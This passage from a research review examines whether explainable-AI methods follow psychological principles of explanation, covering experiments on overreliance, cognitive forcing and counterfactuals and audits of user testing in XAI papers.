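| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 |
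| High risk of bias | 0.28 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 |
| Examples of similar cases | 0.07 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 |

The effect in the low-risk studies is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The differences between types of explanation could also be due to chance. The estimate for counterfactuals is especially uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.21, so they might modestly help or harm decisions.

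Haag argues that explanations help when they fit the task, which would account for the mixed results of earlier studies. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis didn't test it. Most of the variation between studies came from five unusual results, and without them the average effect was still only 0.10. If fit mattered a lot, we might expect more variation among the remaining results.

Many researchers had hoped for complementary performance, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, describes an experiment in which the people and the AI were about equally good at the task. Together they achieved complementary performance when the people could see how confident the AI was. Adding explanations did not improve on this, and it made decisions worse when the AI was wrong. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human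 Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment on two real datasets in which AI predictions generally helped people, but the evidence that explanations helped further was inconclusive. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) states a more general conclusion in its subtitle, "Explanations Rarely Enable Complementary Performance in AI-Advised Decision Making".

These results are evidence against the idea that adding explanations to advice improves decisions. They are weaker evidence about the psychologists' principles, because most of these explanations weren't designed to follow them. Haag also left out experiments in which each person tried several kinds of support, and measured only accuracy, not what people learned. Those limits exclude some of the most direct tests of the principles.

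### Making people think before they accept advice

Hoffman and colleagues warn that people don't necessarily engage with explanations. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* by measuring learning, reasoning that people can learn from an explanation only if they have thought about it.

Gajos and Mamykina showed participants pictures of two meals and asked them to choose the one with more of a particular nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they had learned. Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible. Someone who went from 60% to 70% correct gained 10 of a possible 40 percentage points,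 which is an improvement of 0.25.

Three experiments, with 251, 268 and 221 people, each tested a different form of AI help. In every experiment, people also answered some questions without the AI and were then told only whether they were right. The last column shows how much they learned on those questions.

| AI help | Improvement with the help | Learning afterwards | Learning without AI help |
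|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved people's immediate answers. Only the explanation without a recommendation led to more learning than simple feedback, and a replication with new participants confirmed this. Someone who reads "avocados are a significant source of fat" has to work out which meal it favours, whereas someone who is also given the answer can skip the explanation. The result supports the principle of self-explanation, because people learned more when they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

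More surprisingly, people who answered first didn't learn, though Gajos and Mamykina had expected them to because they had already thought about the question. Apparently, committing to an answer doesn't make people study the reasons for a different one.

No single experiment compared explanations alone with explanations plus recommendations, so we can't conclude from the table that people decide better without a recommendation. The simulated AI was also always right, although participants had read that it might be wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people who receive only an explanation would catch a mistake.

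Withholding a recommendation is also harder in the loan case. A reader still has to work out what a fact about avocados implies, but shares of −10, −6 and −10 plainly point to a refusal. The lender would have to show the officer something less conclusive, such as how applicants with similar debts had repaid, and let the officer weigh it up.

Explanations can also come after the decision. People who were then told whether they were right and given a one-sentence explanation learned about as much as those who saw only an explanation beforehand (0.32 against 0.34 in the third experiment). *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that explanations can help people learn when to rely on themselves and when to rely on AI, by directing their attention to the features that matter. But feedback requires a known answer. A lender may wait years to learn whether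 a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Designs that catch more mistakes

Researchers can only study overreliance if the AI sometimes makes mistakes, so Buçinca and colleagues built mistakes into the simulated AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in three quarters of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing a different ingredient.

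Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note of its confidence when it was unsure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions:

- They made their own choice before seeing the AI's, and could then change it.
- They waited 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image.
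- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The researchers analysed 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Designs that make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

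When the AI was wrong, people given an immediate explanation found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs recovered 19 points of that loss. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, this alone should have raised the overall figure by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, so people must have done about 5 points worse on the meals where the AI was right.

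Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A lender that loses far more from a bad loan than from refusing a good one might accept the exchange if the forcing design mainly prevented bad approvals. We can't tell from the experiment whether the design would do that, because the participants' mistakes were all of one kind and had very little effect on them.

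When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least and found most difficult. But the average ratings differed only slightly. On a 5-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system at 3.78 with an immediate explanation and 3.62 with a forcing design, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

How much people enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition, explains some of this. Buçinca and colleagues split participants in half by their answers to a short questionnaire on it. In the half who enjoyed thinking more, the forcing designs cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%, but this half also liked and trusted the designs less. The other half did not mind the designs, and their overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, though the drop could be due to chance. They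 found the right ingredient more often when the AI was wrong, but didn't significantly improve at the whole task of choosing both the ingredient and its substitute.

In the nutrition experiments, people with a high need for cognition also learned more from the explanation-only design, with a learning score of 0.39 against 0.26 for the rest. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a related result from a study of 1,000 students who used ChatGPT. A general willingness to think influenced their behaviour more than a wish to check whether particular claims were true. A lender that adopted a forcing design might therefore help its most thoughtful officers most, but also annoy them.

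Designers can also leave part of the explanation for the user to complete. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of such partial explanations. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance in both.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation, rather than simply being prone to overreliance, and reports situations in which explanations reduced it. If so, a forcing design doesn't address the cause of overreliance. The lender could instead make the explanation quicker to check than the application itself, so that checking it would be worth an officer's time. Showing the recorded income next to the applicant's payslip would make a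 typing error quick to spot, but no similar comparison shows whether the applicant will repay.

### Contrasts that anticipate a mistake

An explanation can also engage people by addressing what they were about to do. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to predict the foil instead of waiting for someone to name it.

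The task was to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. Natalie, for example, wants to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation lists the ways in which pilates suits her. A contrastive one says that resistance training might build more muscle but that pilates does more for flexibility. The system produces such a sentence in four steps:

1. A model based on an expert's choices scores the exercises for intensity, goals and preferences, and suggests the best.
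2. A second model, based on the choices of people without expertise, predicts what a typical person would pick. That exercise is the foil.
3. The system compares the two exercises using the expert's weights, and keeps only the aspects on which they differ.
4. A language model, GPT-4, turns the differences into sentences and adds background facts, such as that running is good for the heart.

The researchers analysed data from 628 people in five groups. Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group had, then five more alone. The AI's suggestion was wrong on four of the 14.

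| Help | Accepted wrong suggestions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the predicted mistake learned more than those who saw an ordinary explanation. The difference was 8 percentage points, which is less than half a question because the test had only five. But they did not make better decisions while they had the AI's help. About 56% of their answers were correct, compared with 58% for people who saw ordinary explanations.

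It is less clear that predicting the mistake was what improved learning. A contrast with a random exercise did almost as badly as an ordinary explanation, which suggests that a contrast needs a sensible foil, but the direct comparison between predicted and random foils was inconclusive. People whose own first choice was used as the foil did not learn significantly more than those given ordinary explanations, even though this ought to be the best foil because nobody has to guess it. People may attend less to a contrast once they have committed to an answer. They also learned little in the nutrition experiment where they answered first.

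The comparison with the no-AI group is also slightly unfair. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% or kept choosing the same exercise, but only from the groups with AI help. This doesn't affect the comparisons between kinds of explanation.

Contrasts had little chance to reduce overreliance in this experiment because whenever the AI suggested the wrong exercise, the foil was an even worse one. Suppose a loan officer can approve, refuse or ask for more documents, and the right choice is to ask for documents. An explanation of why refusing is better than approving won't lead the officer to that choice. A fairer test would make the foil correct in some cases where the AI is wrong.

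### Counterfactuals and the kinds of input they mention

*User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a University College Dublin thesis, contains the largest set of psychological experiments on counterfactuals in this report. In its first two experiments, with 213 and 313 people, participants generally preferred simple explanations, but this depended on how probable the explanations were, whether they explained causes or effects, and how the problem was presented. Three further experiments, with 127, 136 and 211 people, tested counterfactuals.

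Warren, Keane and Byrne describe the experiment with 127 people in *Features of Explainability* (2022). It used the program that judges whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. Participants predicted its verdict for 40 people and saw its actual verdict after each prediction. One group also saw counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit with 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. A second group also saw a cause ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third saw only the verdict. Everyone then predicted 40 new verdicts without feedback or explanations.

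| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions by 4.6 percentage points over the verdict alone, or about two more correct answers in 40. Their advantage over causal explanations could be due to chance. People were much more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, so a designer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have overestimated the difference in what people learned.

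The kind of input made more difference. People predicted most accurately from inputs with only two possible values, such as a full or empty stomach, and improved at this with practice. They did not improve with inputs that have many possible values, such as weight or drinking time. This pattern held whichever explanation they saw. *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (Warren, Byrne and Keane, 2024) later extended this research.

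The resulting advice is to mention yes-or-no inputs where possible. For the refused loan applicant, this means preferring "if you had not missed a payment" to "if your debt had been 10 instead of 12". The first is easier to understand, but the applicant can act only on the second. A designer could still mention the debt but simplify the explanation by saying that it is "above the limit for someone with your income and payment record" and then giving the figure.

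VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, tested another way to make counterfactuals more useful. They showed 252 people explanations of mock loan refusals. Some saw a single set of values that would have led to approval, and others saw a range for each value. People understood the system better with ranges, both by their own account and on 12 test questions. The format of the explanation (numbers, sentences or pictures) affected how quickly people answered but not how well they understood.

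Our lender's formula shows why ranges help. If the lender says "A debt of 10 would have been enough", the applicant has to guess whether a debt of 9 would be too. Instead, the lender could promise approval to anyone with an income of at least 30, a debt of at most 10 and no more than one missed payment. The worst case within these ranges scores 60 − 30 − 10 = 20, so the promise always holds. With a more complicated model, the designer has to check that every combination within the ranges leads to approval. VanNostrand and colleagues used a method that guarantees this, but some other methods don't.

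These experiments measured how well people understood or predicted a system. People may not use that understanding when they make a decision, as the proxy tasks about meals showed. The near-zero average for counterfactuals in Haag's meta-analysis is consistent with both results, because someone can learn from a counterfactual what the lender's formula does without learning whether an applicant is a good risk.

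### Do well-designed explanations inform or persuade?

Psychological findings could also make explanations more convincing without making them more informative. *Features of Explainability* describes an earlier experiment with a simulated app that gave advice on insulin doses. People who saw contrastive rules reported understanding the app better than people who saw no explanation, but they were no better at predicting what it would advise. Participants also tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. This false sense of understanding, which came from the explanation itself, resembles the illusion of explanatory depth.

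Even people who really understand a model can miss its mistakes. VanNostrand and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how much each input mattered predicted a model's output more accurately but became worse at detecting its mistakes. A loan officer who knows exactly how the lender's formula works may likewise miss a mistyped income because they are busy following the calculation.

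The evidence on placebo explanations is less alarming. In the second fraud study, they did not keep the analysts as confident as real explanations did. But the real explanations did not improve the analysts' decisions, so making them more natural and coherent might raise confidence further without changing those decisions.

The exercise experiment tests psychological tuning more closely, because it varied the explanation while keeping the wrong suggestions the same. When the explanation was shown before the decision, people accepted 58% of these suggestions, whether the explanation was an ordinary one or one that drew a contrast with the predicted mistake.

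Earlier research had found less overreliance when people decided first, but in this experiment those people accepted 59% of wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that contrastive explanations became more persuasive when they came after a decision. People saw reasons against the choice they had just made, and may have abandoned some correct answers as a result. The experiment could not test this because no group made a first choice and then saw an ordinary explanation.

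Trust was a poor sign of good judgement in the same experiment. People who felt more connected to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust, were right more often overall (a correlation of 0.26) but also accepted wrong suggestions more often (0.22). Both results would make sense if trusting people followed the AI more, since it was right most of the time. People's sense of their own competence was unrelated to how much they learned.

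GPT-4 wrote all these explanations, so the experiment also provides evidence about fluent text from language models. When the AI was wrong, people who had its help chose the best exercise only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who answered the same questions alone. But everyone who saw a wrong suggestion also saw an explanation for it, so the wrong suggestions alone may have caused the whole difference. To test this, researchers could give three groups the same wrong suggestions: one with no explanation, one with a fluent explanation, and one with a fluent sentence that gives no reason, such as "Pilates is best for Natalie because it suits her." If the last two groups followed the wrong suggestions equally often, and more often than the first, the fluency would be the cause.

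People's confidence sometimes matches their understanding. VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who felt they understood the loan system and answered confidently tended to score higher on the test questions. In the 2020 experiment on two real datasets, AI help raised people's confidence, and on average their confidence matched their accuracy. Ratings may be more trustworthy when people have just applied an explanation to specific questions, because answering the questions shows them what they don't know. Rozenblit and Keil's participants similarly lost confidence once they had to explain how a zipper works.

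### How much support each principle has

Interaction and exploration have been the hardest principles to assess. Interactive tools did not help the 119 practitioners in the 2024 experiment by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues. A different form of interaction had better results in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which let people rewrite the rules that explained a model and fed their changes back into the model. In a study of 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generation effect, the finding that people learn material better if they produce some of it themselves.

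Letting people edit a model's rules, rather than only read them, can make the model less accurate. When 14 students tried an early version, most preferred rules that matched their own reasoning to more accurate rules supplied by the researchers. One said that the more she focused on accuracy, "the less I used logic." The later version can adjust the numbers in a user's rules, or reorganise the rules, to improve accuracy. Without such changes, a loan officer with a mistaken belief about missed payments could build that mistake into the model and find the model easier to understand as a result.

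The table sets out how far experiments support each principle as a way to improve decisions, learning or understanding.

| Principle | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| People do not necessarily engage with explanations | Forcing designs reduce overreliance but do not raise overall accuracy | Direct |
| Explanation involves self-explanation | People learn more from an explanation when they must work out the answer | Direct for learning, little for decisions |
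| Use differences and contrasts | Predicted foils improve learning, and counterfactuals slightly improve predictions, but neither clearly improves decisions | Mixed |
| Explanation is exploration and interaction | Editing rules helped, but other interactive tools did not | Mixed |
| A trigger creates the need for an explanation | A suggestion on demand did no better or worse than the other forcing designs | Hardly tested |
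| Give a few simple or abnormal causes | Nearly all the experiments measure preferences or judgements | Hardly tested for decisions |
| Trust keeps changing, and explanation is never a one-off | Most experiments consist of a single short session | Hardly tested |

The on-demand design is only a rough test of triggers, because people could click for any reason, including habit. A better test would show one group explanations when the system does something unexpected and show another group the same number at random moments.

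The evidence for the better-supported principles is also limited because it comes from short sessions. The nutrition experiments took people about 6 minutes, the experiment on forcing designs 15, and the one on alcohol limits 28. A loan officer may use the same system for years, and might learn which cases it gets wrong, or might get used to a forced 30-second wait and answer email during it.

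## How far machine-learning work neglects the principles

Several teams have tried to count how often the people who build explanation methods ignore psychological principles, but they have counted different things. For example, a research group that publishes a new attribution method for loan decisions could cite Miller's survey and still compare every applicant with the average one. It could let applicants choose their own foil, as the survey suggests, but never ask an applicant to try this. Or it could test the method on 200 people without having read any psychology. Citing the research, building on it and testing with people are separate matters, and the evidence is much better for some of them than for others.

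### Citing the psychology

In 2017, Miller and colleagues made an early count to support their comparison with Cooper's asylum. The organisers of a workshop on explainable AI had asked researchers to suggest related work, and Miller and colleagues used the resulting list, to which they had not contributed. They set aside a survey of the psychology itself and judged 17 of the remaining 22 papers to be on topic. They then checked whether each paper cited any experimentally supported research on how people explain things. Eleven of the 17 did not. Four did, a fifth both cited such research and based its method on it, and the last cited a work that Miller and colleagues could not find.

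Five papers out of 17 is a low share, but the sample is tiny and the list is older than Miller's survey. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) covers 5,199 XAI papers, found by keyword search and by following citations up to the end of 2022. The computer-science papers cited the psychology papers more often than the psychology papers cited them, whereas they cited the medical papers less often than the medical papers cited them. Miller's survey was one of the ten computer-science works that the computer-science papers cited most, although the LIME paper received three to four times as many citations. These citation patterns show that, by the end of 2022, XAI researchers as a group knew that the psychology research existed.

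It is less clear how much psychology the computer scientists had read. Jacovi also lists the ten psychology works that computer scientists' XAI papers cite most, using a database to assign each work to a field. Two of the ten are papers on attribution methods for neural networks that the database misclassified as psychology. Rozenblit and Keil's paper on the illusion of explanatory depth is among the ten that psychologists' XAI papers cite most, but it is not on the computer scientists' list.

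In *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, Cunningham and Greene (2024) expanded this collection to 20,604 papers, the oldest from 1889, and grouped them into research areas by their citation links. They identified long-established foundations in psychology, statistics and computer science, and measured what share of the possible citations from newer areas to those foundations existed. They concluded that newer areas draw on the foundations only to a limited extent, some much less than others. Papers on contrastive explanation and papers on language processing also cited each other far less than expected from their similar content.

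These results cover more than psychology, since the foundations include statistics and older computer science. The method can also miss indirect influence. A paper that cites Miller's survey instead of the experiments it describes may seem unconnected to psychology even if it uses the findings well. This may be common, since even researchers who test with people seem to get much of their psychology from a few summaries. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of XAI user studies, identifies the works that at least ten of the studies cite. Under theory, it names Miller's argument for building on social science and two sets of guidance for designers, one by Wang and colleagues.

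### Building on it

Counting the methods that rest on psychological findings is harder. Miller and colleagues found one among the 17 papers they examined, and no later audit has repeated the count on a large scale. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, considered doing so for a much larger set but left it for future work. They found the criterion unclear, for instance on how to score a new method that takes its psychology from an earlier one.

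Counterfactual explanations offer the best evidence of this neglect, because psychology has visibly influenced this part of XAI. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods for generating them in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. They suggest that Miller's survey may have convinced the XAI community that counterfactuals matter. But designers then settled many of the details by intuition.

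Designers generally agree that a counterfactual should change only a small number of inputs, and sometimes mention the limits of working memory in passing. The few who specified a number chose anything from one or two up to 30. When researchers at the University of Ulm tested this, people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than explanations with one, a preference the designers' intuition had not predicted.

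Many methods also look for the smallest change in the input that would have altered the output, assuming that people find near alternatives more plausible. Keane and colleagues knew of no study showing which mathematical measure of distance matches people's sense of distance. They point out that a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two, but makes no sense as an alternative. With a careless search on its formula, the lender could similarly tell the applicant that 0.4 missed payments would have been few enough, since 60 − 36 − 4 = 20.

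Psychological ideas can also lose their purpose when researchers turn them into automatic tests. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) lists twelve properties of a good explanation, including contrast, for which it cites Miller. One of the automatic tests it collects checks whether a heat map for one answer, such as "horse", differs from the heat map for another, such as "dog". A method can pass this test without answering any question a person would ask.

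Hoffman and colleagues hold that explanation is interaction. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 XAI papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. About 18% of the papers claimed to study interactive explanations rather than ones the user receives once. Experiments on interactive tools have had mixed results, so this low share is easier to defend than a failure to test anything.

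### Testing with people

The counts of papers that test with people disagree widely.

| Audit | Papers | Share that tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | 14 papers from a 2017 reading list | 29% |
| Keane and colleagues | 117 papers on counterfactuals, up to 2021 | 31% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers that introduced a method at 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers at three conferences, 2023–2025 | 11% |
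| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in a research database | 0.7% |

For the 2017 count, Miller and colleagues looked for evaluations that used data from studies of human behaviour. Four papers had such evaluations and ten did not. The other three on-topic papers were reviews or position papers, which had nothing to evaluate. Suh and colleagues mistakenly cite this count as finding no empirical testing at all.

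Nauta and colleagues searched conference titles for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", then read the papers they found. Only 23% of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field, or about 5% of all the papers. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing.

The 31% for counterfactuals overstates how well the methods had been tested. Many of the 36 user studies that Keane and colleagues found compared giving people counterfactuals with giving them no explanation, which shows whether counterfactuals help in general but not whether a particular method produces good ones. Only 25 papers tested the method they proposed, and only seven compared one method with another. A lender choosing among the 100 methods would have had almost no evidence about which one its applicants would understand best.

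The 0.7% figure has a different problem. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 XAI papers in the research database Scopus. They then searched the titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" followed almost immediately by a word such as "evaluation", "test", "experiment" or "interview". They read the 253 papers that matched, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested with people.

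The filter would have missed many user studies. It would not match an abstract that says "we ran a user study with 200 participants", because "study" was not one of its words, or an abstract that doesn't mention the study at all. The 0.7% is therefore a minimum, since it counts 18,001 unchecked papers as having no tests with people. Suh and colleagues argue that the true share would still be only 7% if their search had missed nine studies out of ten. That is possible, but the share among the papers that Nauta and colleagues read was about 30 times as high as 0.7%. The database probably includes many papers that only apply an existing method to a new problem, and user tests may be rarer among those. The true share for all XAI papers could plausibly be anywhere from a few per cent to 20%.

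Among the papers that passed the filter, 54% tested their explanations with people. This is not an estimate for the field either, because the filter selected papers with phrases that suggest such testing. The other 109 papers used these phrases but did not test their explanations on anyone. Some trained a model on human feedback or compared their explanations with labels that people had written earlier. Others claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

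The tests were often weak. According to Suh and colleagues, 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many tested tools meant for specialists, such as doctors or pilots, on students. Many only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable, yes or no, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one. People readily overrate their understanding, so their yes-or-no answers are very weak evidence of explainability.

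Researchers who test explanations with people can still overlook psychology. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) reviewed more than 200 XAI user studies and found that most ignored psychological findings on how explanation varies between cultures. Some also stated their conclusions too broadly. For example, one concluded that "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should", and the review suggests replacing "humans" with "participants".

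### When a missing user study is not neglect

Some papers do not need a user study. About 19% of those that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do. If the aim is to learn how networks work, other researchers can check the findings directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work and criticise methods that are presented as useful to somebody.

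In the same set of papers, 76% claimed to show a practical benefit, such as finding faults in a model, while 11% reported a user study. Researchers can support such a claim without a user study by finding a fault with their own method. But they know the method well and often know what fault to look for. The data scientists who missed most of the problems planted in the census exercise had neither advantage.

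About 56% of the 617 papers claimed to have checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model, five times as many as reported a user study. People who think faithfulness should come first will find this reasonable, at least for a new method, but it is harder to defend when a paper also claims that its explanations help people.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, mostly academics, who had used XAI methods. Only four had used a user study to check that their explanations were correct. This alone is not a serious failing, since people's reactions cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. But half of the respondents had made explanations for experts in other fields, 29% had made them for people with no expertise, and 44% had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

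### What human-centred guidelines cover

In *Design Principles for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Hughes, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected principles proposed by researchers who describe their work as human-centred. They searched two databases for papers that combined human-centred design with explainable AI, and narrowed the results to 35 papers containing 330 principles. One researcher sorted the principles by subject in discussion with colleagues. An independent coder then repeated the sorting, and the agreement was substantial but far from perfect.

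| Subject | Principles |
|---|---|
| The explanation technique and what it should show | 137 |
| Qualities of the system and its explanations, such as being adaptable or simple | 88 |
| How people think | 23 |
| People's biases and limits | 18 |
| The user, the task and the wider setting | 13 |
| The design process, such as involving users | 51 |

The 23 principles on how people think include five on mental models, and the 18 on biases and limits include four on cognitive load. Together, the two groups make up only 12% of the total, compared with 42% for the technique.

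A count of principles is a crude measure of attention. Two of the papers supplied 70 of the 330, and one principle about mental models can require more design work than several about which numbers to display. Some of the 88 qualities also come close to psychological findings, so the number 23 understates how much psychology these papers contain. For example, seven principles are that explanations should be conversational, which is much like Miller's advice.

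The results also depend on which papers were selected. The 35 papers include neither of the DARPA psychologists' lists, although Hughes and colleagues describe the 2021 list in their background section. Adding all 26 of the psychologists' principles to the 23 on human thinking would give 49 out of 356, or 14%. The technique would still account for 38%, so the imbalance does not depend on this omission.

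More than half of the 35 papers based their principles on user studies, yet those principles are still mostly about what the system should show. The review included only papers dated before November 2023, so it misses most of the recent work on explanations from chatbots, which might pay more attention to conversation.

### Is the gap closing?

There has probably been some progress on citation. Jacovi found that a growing share of XAI papers had authors from more than one field. Suh and colleagues report that the 2017 asylum paper gained roughly 15 citations between 2018 and 2019 and 100 between 2023 and 2024, though the growth of XAI research must account for part of that increase. Papers that cite the argument also may not act on it. Of the 253 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' filter, 11 cited the asylum paper, and five of those had no human evaluation.

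Testing with people has made no such progress. In the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, the share with a user study stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020. Evaluation improved mainly in ways that don't involve people, as the use of automatic measures rose slightly and a smaller share of papers relied on anecdotes alone. Keane and colleagues found that user studies made up a falling share of work on counterfactuals as the number of new methods grew.

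The newest audit also found little change. Moshkovitz and colleagues covered two years' meetings of each of the three conferences, from 2023 to 2025, and between 8.6% and 11.4% of papers at each meeting claimed to include a user study.

The two audits sampled different papers, so the fall from the earlier audit's 22% does not show that testing has halved. In the earlier audit, Nauta and colleagues included conferences on subjects such as web search and data mining, and counted only papers that introduced a method. The newer audit covers fewer conferences and includes work on the insides of networks, which may not be intended for users. It also relies on a language model's answers. When the researchers checked 25 of these by hand, 22 matched their own. An error rate of 12% would be as large as the share of papers with user studies, though whether a paper claims to have run one is an easier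 question than most.

Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from two conferences in the earlier audit, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing). In 2025, 19% of XAI papers at CVPR and 20% at ACL claimed a user study, close to the old average. The percentages reported for CVPR are consistent with a total of only 26 papers, so its 19% may represent just five user studies. Together, the counts suggest that the number of user studies has grown roughly as fast as the number of papers over a decade.

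Some neighbouring fields involve people in their research more often than XAI does. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026), a study of ethics approval in data visualisation research, cites reports that about 90% of papers at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, include a study or evaluation. At IEEE VIS, the leading visualisation conference, 74% of papers in 2024 and 2025 involved human participants. Visualisation is a closer comparison with XAI than CHI is, because much of its research consists of new algorithms for drawing data, while CHI naturally focuses on people. In the more technical branch of visualisation, only 10–30% of papers involved people in the earliest years counted, from 1997, which is similar to the figures for XAI today. By 2012 more than half did.

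## Why the principles are neglected

Researchers have proposed at least seven reasons why so much XAI work makes little use of psychology and seldom involves people. Interviews provide fairly good evidence about who reads explanations inside companies. Hardly anyone has studied how conference reviewing or the law affects what researchers build, so claims about their influence are mostly assertion.

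| Proposed cause | How well documented | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Builders make explanations for engineers | Well, by interviews in companies | Teams that build for the public neglect the principles just as much |
| Organisations see little demand from users | By interviews in one industry | Trials show strong demand, and organisations still provide nothing |
| User studies are slow and costly, and reviewers do not reward them | The costs are real, but the effect of reviewing is asserted | Papers with user studies get better reviews than papers without |
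| The psychology is scattered and written for other readers | Partly, by citation analysis | Good summaries appear, and practice stays the same |
| Authors think their explanations are obviously clear | Visible in papers, but nobody has counted it | Authors accurately predict how many readers will understand |
| The principles are hard to apply | Psychologists admit it, but nobody has tested it on developers | Developers ignore ready-made versions too |
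| Laws ask for disclosure without checking comprehension | Mostly asserted | Companies that must test comprehension explain no better |

### Explanations for engineers

Engineers who read explanations of their own models already know what the inputs mean and what the output is being compared with, so they have little reason to find out what someone unfamiliar with the model would need. If only engineers read most explanations, most builders never face the problem that the psychological principles address, which is explaining a model to people who lack that knowledge.

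*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that explanations stay with model developers. It reports interviews with about 50 people in roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the other 30 described how their organisations used them. The most common readers of the explanations were machine-learning engineers, who mainly wanted to check what a model had learned before releasing it.

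Bhatt and colleagues describe eight of these uses in detail. Five served engineers, three served professionals such as loan officers, and none served the people whom the decisions affected. In all eight cases, the organisations compared explanation methods by mathematical criteria. For the loan officers, the criterion was completeness, which means roughly that the shares add up to the output. Our lender's attribution passes that test, and would pass even if no loan officer could understand it.

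Some of the reasons for keeping explanations internal had little to do with psychology, so knowing Miller's survey would not have removed them. Certain explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and others could help an outsider reconstruct private data from the model. Explanations also often contradicted experts' judgement because the model had picked up coincidental patterns, so organisations preferred to use the explanations to find faults in the model.

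More recent interviews suggest that practitioners do care about other readers. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 practitioners and researchers who work on language software. Most wanted to use explanations to justify a model's output, often to users or clients who would not otherwise trust it. All 15 used SHAP, LIME or both. These tools suit engineers, but 11 of the participants said their methods did not meet their goals. One of the main difficulties they described was that an explanation could make sense to them and still be unclear to a client.

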